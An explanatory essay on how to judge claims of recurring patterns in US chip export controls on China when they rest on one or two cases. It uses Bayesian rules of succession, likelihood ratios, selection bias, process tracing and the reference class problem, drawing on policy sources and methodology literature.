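# Judging claims of recurring patterns in AI geopolitics that rest on one or two cases

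## What a structural pattern claim says

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips used to train and run advanced AI systems, and of the machines that make those chips. It does this through export controls, which are government rules that require a licence to send goods, software or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licences. After four years of restrictions, waivers and Chinese countermeasures, commentators have claimed that chip controls always backfire, or that Washington retreats whenever Beijing retaliates. These are structural pattern claims, meaning claims that a certain kind of event regularly leads to a certain outcome because of lasting features of the situation. The evidence is often one or two episodes. An episode is a single historical occurrence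 that someone offers as an instance of the pattern.

In Foreign Policy In Focus in 2026, for example, the columnist Imran Khalid treats China's progress in chipmaking as an instance of how economic coercion works in general: "the more you restrict, the more you incentivize the other side" to start building the missing goods for itself. This claim is hard to check because Khalid does not specify what counts as restricting, how much building would support the rule, or by when. He also does not specify whether the rule covers only chips or every sanction that one state has imposed on another. Khalid grants that the controls delayed China's access to the most advanced production by several years, but does not make clear whether that delay counts against the rule or is consistent with it.

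### The six parts of a claim

A complete pattern claim has a trigger, an outcome, a time allowed between them, the range of cases it covers, a mechanism linking the trigger to the outcome, and the exceptions its author admits in advance. Khalid gives a trigger and an outcome, and hints at a mechanism.

Even the trigger is hard to define, because US chip policy usually tightens some controls while loosening others. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for Congress, describes an October 2023 package that required licences for more chips but also made exceptions for some foreign-owned factories in China. The rule of November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. It also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule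 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients. The Bureau of Industry and Security's own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the remote-access control as a way to stop companies getting round existing restrictions. On that reading, the control maintains existing policy and is arguably not a new trigger.

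The affiliates rule is even harder to count. It extended the restrictions of the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, to companies owned by listed organisations. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule on 30 September 2025 and suspended it on 10 November, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The restrictions applied for about six weeks, followed by a suspension of more than a year during which they could return.

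The date of a policy change can also be unclear. The Congressional Research Service dates the control on Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, to May 2025. *Back to the Future*, a note by the research firm Rhodium Group on the reversal of that control, gives 9 April, the day of the letter to Nvidia. President Trump announced sales of the stronger H200 on 8 December 2025, but the licensing policy did not change until five weeks later, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). To identify China's response, an analyst has to decide when it could have begun.

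| Date | Measure | What it did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First chip rules | Required licences for certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and for chipmaking equipment for certain uses | Congressional Research Service |
| October 2023 | Update | Extended licensing to chips that fell just below the 2022 thresholds | Congressional Research Service |
| December 2024 | Memory and equipment rules | Restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more equipment; put 140 more organisations on the Entity List | Congressional Research Service |
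| 9 April 2025 | H20 restriction | Required Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20 in China | Rhodium Group |
| July–August 2025 | H20 reversal | Let H20 sales resume, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government | Congressional Research Service |
| 30 September 2025 | Affiliates rule | Extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50% in the hands of listed organisations | Rhodium Group; Bureau of Industry and Security |
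| 10 November 2025 | Affiliates suspension | Paused that rule for a year; BIS has since prolonged the pause to 10 January 2027 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 13 January 2026 | H200 approval | Opened sales of the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review, subject to security requirements | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 19 November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Required licences for advanced chips bound for data centres, anywhere, that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Morrison Foerster |

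Six of these nine measures tightened the controls and three eased them, if the affiliates rule counts once on each side.

The outcome needs a measure, because "building" could mean more state money, more sales by Chinese suppliers, or a Chinese chip as good as the one that BIS blocks. Khalid puts China's self-sufficiency in chipmaking equipment at 13.6% in 2024. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the domestic share of China's equipment market at 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025 in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. The two figures for 2024 presumably use different definitions, and the gap between them is larger than the growth CSIS reports for the following year. CSIS adds that the gains probably reflect equipment for older generations of chip. It judges that the controls have so far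 held China to roughly the 7-nanometre generation at the leading edge. The pattern therefore appears in market share but not, or not yet, in the best chips.

That "yet" is possible because the claim has no time limit, so any failure of the outcome to appear can be treated as a delay. The choice of time window can also reverse the conclusion. CSIS notes that China's output of integrated circuits fell by 9.8% in 2022 "following the imposition of export controls". BIS introduced those controls in October, more than nine months into the year, so most of the fall needs another explanation. With a window starting in January 2022, the whole fall would be counted as an effect of the controls.

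Within a paragraph, Khalid widens the range of the claim from one industry in one country to economic coercion in general. This changes the reference class, the set of past cases with which an analyst compares a new one. The reference class for US chip controls on China is a handful of measures by one government against one rival, while the class for economic coercion also includes oil embargoes and asset freezes. Most cases in the wider class have nothing to do with semiconductors, so evidence from chip controls does not necessarily apply to them.

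The CSIS essay explains its mechanism much better than Khalid's column does. Chinese officials had pressed domestic companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, with little success, because foreign chips were better. Export controls meant that these companies might lose foreign supply altogether, which gave them their own reason to buy at home. Chinese suppliers then gained customers whose needs matched their plans. Each step should leave evidence that a sceptic can look for. The mechanism also suggests where the pattern should be weak. A company can switch only if a tolerable domestic substitute exists, which is much more likely for an ordinary industrial chip than for the most advanced AI processor.

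Exceptions are legitimate if the author names them beforehand. This applies to supporters of the controls as much as to critics. Rhodium Group argued in 2025 that it was premature to call the controls a failure, partly because the US had been slow to close loopholes and Huawei had obtained chip components through front companies. That may well be right, but the claim that "controls work when the government enforces them properly" becomes impossible to refute if every disappointing result counts as proof of poor enforcement.

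It matters whether a prediction was written before or after the event because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was. CSIS writes that US policymakers in 2022 "presumably recognized" that China would try harder to become self-sufficient, though perhaps not how fast. That judgement was made years later, so it is worth less than something published at the time. ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) was published on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rules. No later event could contradict its headline, since controls that "may" prove self-defeating also may not. The summary contains a firmer prediction, which could have proved wrong, that controls on older equipment "will inflict collateral damage" on American companies.

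### "Always", "usually" and "more often than otherwise"

The word that links the trigger to the outcome determines how strong a claim is and what evidence would refute it. Let P(O | T) be the probability that the outcome O follows the trigger T within the time allowed.

"Always" means that P(O | T) = 1, so a single clear miss refutes it. Khalid comes close to this in reporting that a May 2026 CSIS assessment found "every tightening" had prompted China to double down on state-backed investment. The localization essay makes the weaker claim that the controls taken together sped up the drive for self-reliance. So does CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, which describes China "doubling down" on efforts that it was already subsidising. The weaker claim treats the four years of controls as one long episode, whereas the "every tightening" claim treats them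 as half a dozen separate confirmations, each of which needs its own evidence.

"Usually" means that P(O | T) is greater than one half, so a single miss doesn't refute the claim. To refute it, a critic needs a full list of triggers, including those after which nothing much happened, and must show that the outcome failed to follow at least half of them. The cases where nothing much happened are the hardest to collect because few people write about them.

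"More often than otherwise" means that the outcome is more likely when the trigger is present than when it is absent, or P(O | T) > P(O | not T). The claim is false if the outcome is equally likely or less likely with the trigger. Testing it requires a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in the reference class, or in any comparable stretch of time. The base rate for Chinese state support is high. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cites a 2006 national plan that already called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, a state fund's investment in the toolmaker AMEC in 2015, and $1.3 billion of state support for its competitor Naura in 2021. The Naura support came before the Biden administration's rules but after the first Trump administration had put Huawei and other Chinese companies on the Entity List, so whether it belongs to the period "without controls" depends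 on how the trigger is defined.

Suppose Beijing put substantial new money into chips in nine years out of ten regardless of what Washington did. If the six tightenings came in different years, and each year was independent of the others, the chance that new money would follow all six is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. The "always" claim would then more likely than not fit all six cases, even though the controls had no effect. Conversely, if a control raised the chance of some rare Chinese breakthrough from 5% to 15%, "usually" would be false but "more often than otherwise" would be true, and the increase would matter a great deal to a strategist.

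Khalid's "the more … the more" is also a comparison, and taken literally it implies that less restriction should mean less incentive to build. The easings of US controls offer early evidence on this. When Washington let the H20 back into China, Rhodium Group expected Chinese investment in Huawei's alternatives to continue, and saw a new motive for it, since better domestic chips would push the US to relax its rules further. CSIS reports that after the H200 approval, the Chinese government encouraged companies to avoid American chips unless they had no choice. A defender of the claim could fairly reply, as Rhodium Group also points out, that Chinese buyers had learned from three years of controls to hedge against the next crackdown, and that one concession does not undo this. But Khalid would then have to state a different claim, that tightening raises the incentive to build and easing does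 not lower it.

### Analogies and trends

Two other kinds of statement are often mistaken for pattern claims. One is an analogy, which holds that one case resembles another. For example, Rhodium Group compares Huawei's efforts to run software written for Nvidia's chips on its own Ascend processors with its development of HarmonyOS, a phone system that kept Android apps working until a fully independent version was ready in 2024. The comparison suggests what Huawei might try, but not how often such efforts succeed. A critic can challenge it by finding a difference that matters between the two cases, and Rhodium Group itself warns that the technical obstacles are substantial. The analogy becomes a pattern claim only when someone uses these two cases to argue that Chinese companies generally escape dependence this way.

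A trend is a measured series. The Congressional Research Service puts US exports of chipmaking equipment to China at $6.8 billion in 2021, $5.1 billion in 2022, $4.4 billion in 2023 and $4.2 billion in 2024, excluding sales through third countries. Better measurement could correct these numbers, but their accuracy doesn't depend on any theory of why exports fell. The export controls may have blocked sales, or Chinese buyers may have turned to other suppliers, and the largest drop came in 2022, mostly before the October rules.

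Some statements use the word "trend" without measuring one. Morrison Foerster calls the "long-term trend line" of expanding US controls clear, while conceding that it has moved in fits and starts. It gives no unit of measurement, and the H200 approval has to count as one of the interruptions. *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack*, published in January 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, warned companies against treating that winter's truce as a break in the longer trend of economic rivalry. The remote-access rule arrived ten months later, which supports the warning. But the warning set no deadline, so several more years of calm would not have refuted it.

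### Why strategists use such claims anyway

AI policy has few precedents. No government had tried to hold back a rival's AI industry by restricting its access to chips before 2022, and there have been only a few cases since. A strategist who wanted thirty cases before judging a pattern would have to wait decades.

Some participants think there is much less time than that. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, sets out the argument, made by Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls, that AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors, so the US has limited time to use its lead in computing power. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others answer with the pattern claim that tighter controls would only speed up Chinese self-reliance. Both sides have to take a position before the evidence improves.

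Refusing to generalise does not avoid the problem either, because anyone who recommends a policy has to assume something about the strength of China's domestic response, which is the subject of the backfire claim. Rhodium Group estimates that, with strict enforcement, the computing power installed in the US would be 12 times what Chinese companies could use in 2027. By 2030 the multiple would be 17 if China's chip production grows weakly and 5 if it grows well, a more than threefold difference. An explicit pattern claim at least lets others see the assumption and challenge it.

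Officials also face deadlines. Data centres that already supplied significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain a licence. The suspension of the affiliates rule expires on 10 January 2027, and officials deciding whether to extend it again will have to judge the risk of Chinese retaliation from the episodes on record.

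## How much one or two cases can prove

Suppose those officials find two past episodes in which Beijing retaliated and Washington then made concessions, and none in which Washington held firm. The crudest way to forecast a third episode is to count the past ones, and the standard formula for this is the rule of succession. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied it in the eighteenth century to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far.

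Let p be the true rate at which the pattern holds. Laplace assumed complete ignorance at the start, so that every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely. If the cases are independent, the chance of two hits in two cases is p². Seeing two hits therefore shifts weight towards the higher values of p, in proportion to p². The area under the curve p² between 0 and 1 is one third, so multiplying by 3 makes the weights add up to 1. The chance of a hit in the next case is the average of p under these new weights:

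∫₀¹ p × 3p² dp = 3/4

With s hits in n cases, the same steps give (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is the share of hits after adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the record.

A 75% chance is far from "always". The chance that the true rate exceeds 90% is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, and the chance that the pattern would hold in all of the next ten cases is 3/13, or 23%.

Low rates remain possible too. A second method, which needs no prior assumption about p, finds the rates at which two hits out of two would be surprising. At a rate of about 22%, two hits would occur 5% of the time, since 0.22 squared is roughly 0.05. Statisticians call 22% the one-sided 95% lower bound. A pattern that fails three times out of four is just above that bound, and it would have a perfect record after two cases about 6% of the time.

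The starting assumption, or prior, also matters a lot when there are only two cases. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. Under this prior, the chance of a hit in the next case is (s + ½)/(n + 1), so the chance of a third hit rises to 83%. The chance that the true rate exceeds 90% nearly doubles, to 51%. If a sceptic instead starts with a prior equivalent to one hit in ten earlier cases, two new hits raise the chance of another to only 25%.

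| Hits without a miss | Chance of a hit next time (Laplace) | Chance of a hit next time (Jeffreys) | Chance that the true rate exceeds 90% (Laplace) | 95% lower bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 75% | 19% | 5% |
| 2 | 75% | 83% | 27% | 22% |
| 5 | 86% | 92% | 47% | 55% |
| 10 | 92% | 95% | 69% | 74% |
| 29 | 97% | 98% | 96% | 90% |

Raising the lower bound to 90% takes 29 hits in a row, and US chip policy has not produced that many episodes of any kind.

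### What would have happened anyway

Counting the cases that fit a claim gives each one the same weight, however common the outcome is. The likelihood ratio takes that base rate into account. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds on the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds.

If the outcome always follows the trigger, it is certain to follow in both of two cases. If the trigger makes no difference, the probability of the outcome occurring in both cases is its base rate squared. Seeing it in both therefore multiplies the odds of "always" over "no difference" by 1/0.1², or 100, if the outcome normally occurs 10% of the time, but only by 1/0.8², or about 1.6, if it normally occurs 80% of the time. Someone who began with odds of 20 to 1 against the "always" claim would end up about 83% confident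 in it in the first situation and 7% confident in the second.

At the 90% base rate assumed earlier for new Chinese state money, two hits multiply the odds by 1.2, and six multiply them by only 1.9.

These ratios depend on the rival claim. If the rival claim is that the outcome follows the trigger seven times in ten, two confirming cases only double the odds of "always". So two good cases may give a commentator excellent evidence that chip controls matter but almost none that they always have the same result.

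The calculation also assumes that the two cases are independent, but episodes of US-China diplomacy often aren't. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, give the general rule, which is to judge how probable each new piece of evidence is given the earlier pieces. Suppose that, without any pattern, Washington concedes after one retaliation in ten, but that a second concession during the same trade truce is 70% likely once it has made the first. Two concessions then raise the odds of the pattern 14-fold rather than 100-fold, because the second adds little evidence.

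### Patterns chosen after the fact

The discussion so far has covered claims that people make before they look at the cases. Commentators usually notice what two recent episodes have in common and then make the claim.

Suppose a columnist has two cases and 20 candidate patterns, none of them real. The patterns might concern retaliation, election years, the Chinese leadership's calendar or Nvidia's lobbying. Each has a one in two chance of fitting any given case, so it has a one in four chance of fitting both. If the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one fits both cases is 1 − 0.75^20, or about 99.7%, and on average five will. The columnist can therefore expect to find a pattern that fits both cases even though none is real.

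If one of the 20 is a rule that never fails, someone who chooses at random among the patterns that fit will pick it about 20% of the time. Real candidates overlap, which makes the problem smaller, since "chip controls backfire" and "economic coercion backfires" tend to succeed or fail together. But even five independent candidates would produce at least one false fit 76% of the time.

The columnist may object that they never searched through 20 patterns and had only one idea, which seemed to fit. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain why that is no defence. They distinguish four procedures: running the only possible test, running one test chosen in advance from several, running one test chosen after seeing the data, and running many tests and reporting the best. Researchers accused of the last often reply, truthfully, that they ran just one test. Gelman and Loken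 think most of them chose that test after seeing the data and would have chosen another, just as reasonably, had the data been different. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, adds that even counting every analysis a researcher ran is therefore not enough.

One of their examples is a 2011 study by the psychologist Daryl Bem, which reported that students could foresee where an erotic picture would appear on a screen, but not where other pictures would. Bem replied to critics that his hypothesis about erotic pictures came from earlier work and predated the data. Gelman and Loken accept this but point out that the same scientific hypothesis matched many possible statistical results. For example, worse-than-chance results with the erotic pictures would also have fit the theory, since arousal might interfere with foresight.

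"Backfire" is at least as broad a term. To the three measures already mentioned (state money, Chinese suppliers' sales and better Chinese chips), a commentator could add successful workarounds. If each of these four had a 50% chance of occurring even without the control, independently of the others, at least one would occur after 94% of controls, and two controls out of two would count as backfiring 88% of the time. If the commentator could choose any of the four measures but had to use the same one for both cases, the figure would be 68%. If the measure were fixed beforehand, it would be 25%.

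Post hoc fitting means building or adjusting an explanation after seeing the outcomes it is meant to explain. It need not involve dishonesty, and a pattern found this way may still be true. But the two cases that suggested the pattern can't also count at full weight as evidence for it. Rubin (2017) considers several statistical remedies in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, including preregistration, where researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data. A commentator can do something similar by publishing the claim before the next case occurs.

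### Cases chosen because the outcome occurred

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because the outcome occurred, which leaves out cases where the pattern failed. If journalists write only about controls that backfired, every reported case will be a backfire whatever the true rate, so two reported backfires are no evidence of a pattern (the likelihood ratio is 1). Weaker selection also inflates the apparent rate. Suppose controls backfire half the time and journalists are four times as likely to write about those that do. Then 80% of reported cases will be backfires, and two reported cases will both be backfires 64% of the time, compared with 25% for two cases drawn at random.

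The political scientist Barbara Geddes showed how far this can mislead serious scholars. Her paper *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990) examined the theory that suppressing trade unions helps poor countries to grow. The theory's supporters had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown fast and kept labour under tight control. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Differences in repression statistically accounted for 56% of the differences in growth among East Asian countries, but only 7% across the developing world, where more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly on average. Governments of slow-growing countries suppressed unions about as often as those of fast-growing ones.

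The East Asian comparison is the more instructive failure because the bias was unintentional. Regional specialists studied the region they knew, but East Asia had grown unusually fast, so choosing countries by region was almost the same as choosing them for their growth. An analyst who knows chips well and draws every case from chips takes a similar risk if controls have had their most visible results there.

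Geddes also describes a theory that rested, in effect, on two data points. In the early 1960s the economist Albert Hirschman argued that Chile's inflation would subside as rival groups learned that trying to match one another's pay and price rises was futile. Inflation had fallen from 33% in 1959 to 5% in 1960 and was 10% in 1961, when the study ended. It then climbed again. Geddes attributes the two years of low inflation to the stabilisation policy of a conservative president who had won with 31% of the vote. Choosing when to end the study had the same effect as choosing which cases to include, and a verdict on chip controls written in any particular month can have the same problem.

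Selection bias can come from the historical record as well as from the researcher's choice of cases. *Designing Social Inquiry* (King, Keohane and Verba 1994), a standard text on research methods, gives the study of deterrence as an example. Scholars often looked at acute crises, but a threat that works early prevents the crisis, so their samples left out those successes. The record on export controls has the same gap, because a supplier that quietly turns away a doubtful customer for fear of penalties leaves no episode to write about.

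The bias can also make a pattern look weaker than it is. King and colleagues imagine a student estimating how much each accounting course adds to a graduate's starting salary. The true figure is $10,000, but the student looks only at graduates who earn at least $100,000 and gets $5,000. Cutting off part of the range of outcomes tends to shrink an estimated effect, and if the outcome doesn't vary at all, the effect can't be estimated. A study of only the most dramatic Chinese advances could therefore understate how much controls contributed to them. Critics of the backfire claim rarely mention this point in its favour.

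### The objection to small numbers

Comparisons of a few cases usually follow rules that John Stuart Mill published in 1843. Under the method of agreement, if several cases have the same outcome and only one earlier circumstance in common, that circumstance is the cause. Under the method of difference, if two cases are alike except that one has a circumstance the other lacks, and only that case has the outcome, the circumstance is the cause or part of it.

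In 1991 the sociologist Stanley Lieberson objected that this reasoning assumes causes never fail, never combine and are always measured accurately. Sekhon largely agrees in *Quality Meets Quantity*, and notes that Mill knew these limits and mocked people who applied the methods to the affairs of nations. The reasoning is attractive because two cases could settle a question if causes never failed and measurements were perfect, but they can't once chance plays a part.

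King and colleagues put the requirement into a formula for the number of observations a study needs:

n = σ² / [(1 − R²) × S² × V]

Here σ² is the variation in the outcome that known causes leave unexplained, S² is how much the suspected cause varies from case to case, and V is the uncertainty the researcher will tolerate, measured as the square of the standard error. R² runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the suspected cause moves with the other causes under consideration. In the easiest circumstances, when σ² is low, S² is high and R² is 0, they suggest "probably more than five but fewer than twenty" observations.

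Chip controls are far from the easiest case. ChatGPT appeared within two months of the first rules, so the controls and the worldwide rush for AI chips have risen together. If R² were 0.9, the formula would call for ten times as many observations as it does with no overlap, or more than fifty. A formula for linear relationships fits this subject loosely at best, but it illustrates the problem. A third or fourth tightening during the same boom adds little because the two explanations remain just as hard to separate. Analysts would learn more from an easing of controls during the boom or a tightening after it.

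King and colleagues conclude that a single observation "is not a useful technique for testing hypotheses or theories" unless other researchers can compare it with their own observations. They say this objection does not apply to a case study that contains many observable implications of a theory, because each implication is itself an observation.

### What one well-chosen case can do

Defenders of case studies reply that some cases deserve much more weight than others. The political scientist Harry Eckstein argued this in 1975, in work that *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (Seawright and Gerring, 2008) calls pioneering. He proposed looking for crucial cases. A theory gains a lot of support if it succeeds where it seemed least likely to, and loses a lot if it fails where it seemed most likely to succeed.

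The claim that export controls backfire by spurring Chinese industry depends on China being able to make a tolerable substitute, so the most advanced AI processors are its hardest test and ordinary industrial chips its easiest. Suppose a Chinese processor equal to Nvidia's best has a 5% chance of appearing within three years if controls do nothing to spur Chinese industry, and a 25% chance if they do. Its appearance would multiply the odds of the backfire claim by five. A claim that something always happens would need about seven independent confirming cases to gain as much, if the outcome would occur 80% of the time even were the claim false.

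Most episodes are not crucial in Eckstein's sense, but an analyst can still learn from them by process tracing. This means testing a causal claim within one case by looking for the traces each step should have left. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) explains four tests devised by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, using as its example the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", about the killing of a racehorse trainer named Straker.

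A straw-in-the-wind test makes a hypothesis slightly more or less likely. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", the stable dog did nothing in the night, so it may have known the intruder. Failing a hoop test rules out a hypothesis, but passing one adds little support. The suspect Simpson had a possible murder weapon, and would have been cleared without one. Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports a hypothesis, though its absence proves little. The drugged curry came from Straker's own household, so the plot began there. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest, but Collier notes that single tests of this kind are rare in social science.

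The same tests apply to chip controls. In a hypothetical case, a Chinese carmaker replaced an American chip supplier with a Chinese one after October 2022, either because it feared losing the American supply or because subsidies had made the Chinese chip cheaper. The probabilities below are invented.

| Test | Evidence | Probability if fear drove the switch | Probability if subsidies did | Effect on the odds of fear if found | Effect if absent |
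|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The annual report praises self-reliance | 60% | 50% | × 1.2 | × 0.8 |
| Hoop | The search for a new supplier began after the controls | 95% | 40% | × 2.4 | ÷ 12 |
| Smoking gun | A memo recommends a worse Chinese chip because Washington could cut off the better one | 20% | 1% | × 20 | × 0.8 |
| Doubly decisive | The company switched only the parts at risk from controls, though subsidies covered all of them | 95% | 2% | × 48 | ÷ 20 |

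Fairfield and Charman would drop the four names and keep the probabilities, because evidence differs in degree and the names hide how much. They measure the weight of evidence in decibels, as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and suggest treating about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, as decisive. One published example of a smoking gun, with probabilities of 20% and 5%, reaches only 6 decibels. Two hits at a 10% base rate give 20 decibels. At an 80% base rate, each hit gives about one decibel, so it would take 31 hits to reach 30.

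They also insist that rival explanations be concrete. "The controls did not cause it" covers subsidies, the AI boom and many other causes, and the same memo may be likely under one of these and unlikely under another. They suggest spelling out the ways two causes may have worked together, such as mostly fear with some help from subsidies.

When the evidence is someone's statement, the analyst has to ask how likely that person was to make it if it were false. Nvidia loses sales to export controls, so its executives have reason to warn of Chinese self-reliance whether or not the warning is true, and the warning by itself is weak evidence.

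Someone has to make up the numbers, and Fairfield and Charman admit that they involve "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". They recommend rerunning the analysis with different starting odds and likelihood ratios. The numbers are most useful for finding exactly where analysts disagree. Two analysts who argue about whether controls backfire may discover that they differ only over how likely the memo would be if the subsidy explanation were true.

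Even a perfect investigation of the carmaker establishes only why one company switched. It does not give the rate at which other companies switch, and Lieberson is right about that, as are King and his co-authors. Two such investigations count as two hits, and the rate remains as uncertain as Laplace's formula implies. But the case study can help identify the conditions that led to the switch. If the memo shows that the company switched only because a tolerable Chinese chip existed, an analyst has grounds to expect the same from other carmakers and much weaker grounds to expect it from a company training frontier AI models.

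One case can, however, refute an "always" claim. Geddes tested part of the sociologist Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions, that foreign military threats set off revolutionary crises, on Latin American countries with the social conditions the theory required. Of eight serious military defeats, only Bolivia's in 1935 was followed by a revolution within twenty years. Any one of the other seven would be enough to refute a claim that defeat always leads to revolution under those conditions.

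Sekhon replies that the same data support a weaker claim, that defeat makes revolution more likely. One of the eight defeats led to revolution. Geddes found two revolutions in the roughly 64 other twenty-year periods, which cover nine countries over some 160 years, a rate of about 3%. The support is thin, since even if defeat had no effect, eight periods at a 3% rate would include at least one revolution about 22% of the time.

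A case must also clearly contradict a rule to refute it. If analysts misjudge one outcome in ten, they have a 10% chance of recording a counterexample even when the rule always holds. If the outcome instead occurs half the time, that chance is 50%. One recorded counterexample therefore cuts the odds of "always" against "half the time" by a factor of five, but doesn't rule "always" out. Disputes over whether a control "really" backfired often involve this kind of uncertainty, and they are hard to settle when nobody wrote down beforehand what would count as a counterexample.

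## Choosing which past cases to compare

A base rate depends on which past cases an analyst counts, and there is usually more than one defensible choice. Suppose an official wants to know how likely Beijing is to retaliate against the remote-access rule of November 2026. The official could look at how Beijing responded to earlier US chip controls on China, since the rule is one of these, or to other restrictions introduced during trade truces, since Washington introduced the rule during one. If Beijing retaliated against 70% of the chip controls and 20% of the truce-time restrictions (both figures are invented), the official would have two accurate base rates that support opposite forecasts.

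Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability as a long-run frequency, saw that a single event has no frequency until someone assigns it to a class. Combining the two classes into one, chip controls during a truce, doesn't help much. If there are only a few such cases, the rate among them could be anything from 0 to 100% without contradicting the 70% or the 20%. If the new rule is the only one, there is no past rate to use. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That leaves open how many cases make statistics reliable, and what to do when two classes are equally narrow.

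The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that other definitions of probability have the same problem. For example, someone who treats probability as a degree of belief can avoid choosing a class only by giving up any rule for how past frequencies should shape belief. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) concludes that statistical tools can keep the problem small for people who make many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case like the official's.

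### When reference classes have worked

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the idea behind reference class forecasting in the 1970s. The forecaster takes an outside view, predicting from how similar cases turned out rather than from the details of the present one. Kahneman often explained this with the example of a textbook he and some colleagues wrote for Israeli schools, which they expected to finish in about two years but which took eight. After they made that estimate, one of them, an expert on curricula, recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years.

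Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher at Oxford, turned the idea into a procedure for large construction projects. Planners collect finished projects of the same type, work out how far each ran over budget, and raise their own estimate to match. If half of 60 metro lines went at least 40% over budget, a city that wants an even chance of staying within budget should add 40% to its estimate.

The method also works for everyday tasks. *Inside Outside View*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which students imagined how, where and when they would do their Christmas shopping. They expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a control group expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. In another experiment, people completed a task one day before the deadline on average, which matched when they remembered completing similar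 tasks.

In each of these successes, there were many past cases, and the new case differed from them no more than they differed from one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, treats the second condition as a test and says that a forecaster whose new case fails it is making an analogy. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) stated the requirement more strictly, saying that the data should be close to independent draws from a single distribution. The economist Robin Hanson replied that the research they were discussing included no such condition. Hanson has a point, since Kahneman's curriculum teams weren't identical draws. But US chip controls would fail a much looser standard, because there are few of them and officials designed several to fix problems with earlier ones.

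### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky and Hanson's disagreement later became part of a longer debate about whether base rates are any use in forecasting advanced AI. A LessWrong user called taw dismissed the "singularity", Yudkowsky's term for an explosion in machine intelligence, because it belonged to the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", whose success rate taw put at 0%. Hanson reached a very different forecast by choosing a class of perhaps four occasions on which growth suddenly sped up: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* calls such exchanges "reference class tennis", because each side can always answer with the class that suits it.

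Taw's class consists of predictions, so its rate is the share that came true. Hanson's consists of events that happened, so it can suggest how often growth speeds up but not how often people who expect a speed-up are right. Because these are different quantities, someone could accept both sets of figures.

Yudkowsky suspects, as he wrote in the 2005 exchange, that analogies "tend to be chosen after the analogizer has already decided" on the answer. If so, choosing a reference class is another form of post hoc fitting, and a rate of 12 in 16 or 0 in 50 only makes it look more rigorous.

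*Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) argues that forecasters should stop using the term. Kokotajlo had earlier recommended using the outside view much more, but came to think that people applied the label to almost anything, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, distrusting claims that sound weird, and correcting for a suspected bias by whatever amount feels right. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. The experiments support only those uses, and in his view the others gain unearned credibility from sharing the name. A commentator who says that "on the outside view" Washington will back down may have counted cases, extended a trend or relied on a hunch.

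A later reviewer on the forum thought that Kokotajlo went too far in advising people to avoid the term "outside view". The reviewer pointed out that people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism", and that the advice had tended to make conversations worse. Kokotajlo answered that other people had told him it helped. Both had only anecdotes, but asking which cases a speaker has in mind takes very little effort, whichever of them is right.

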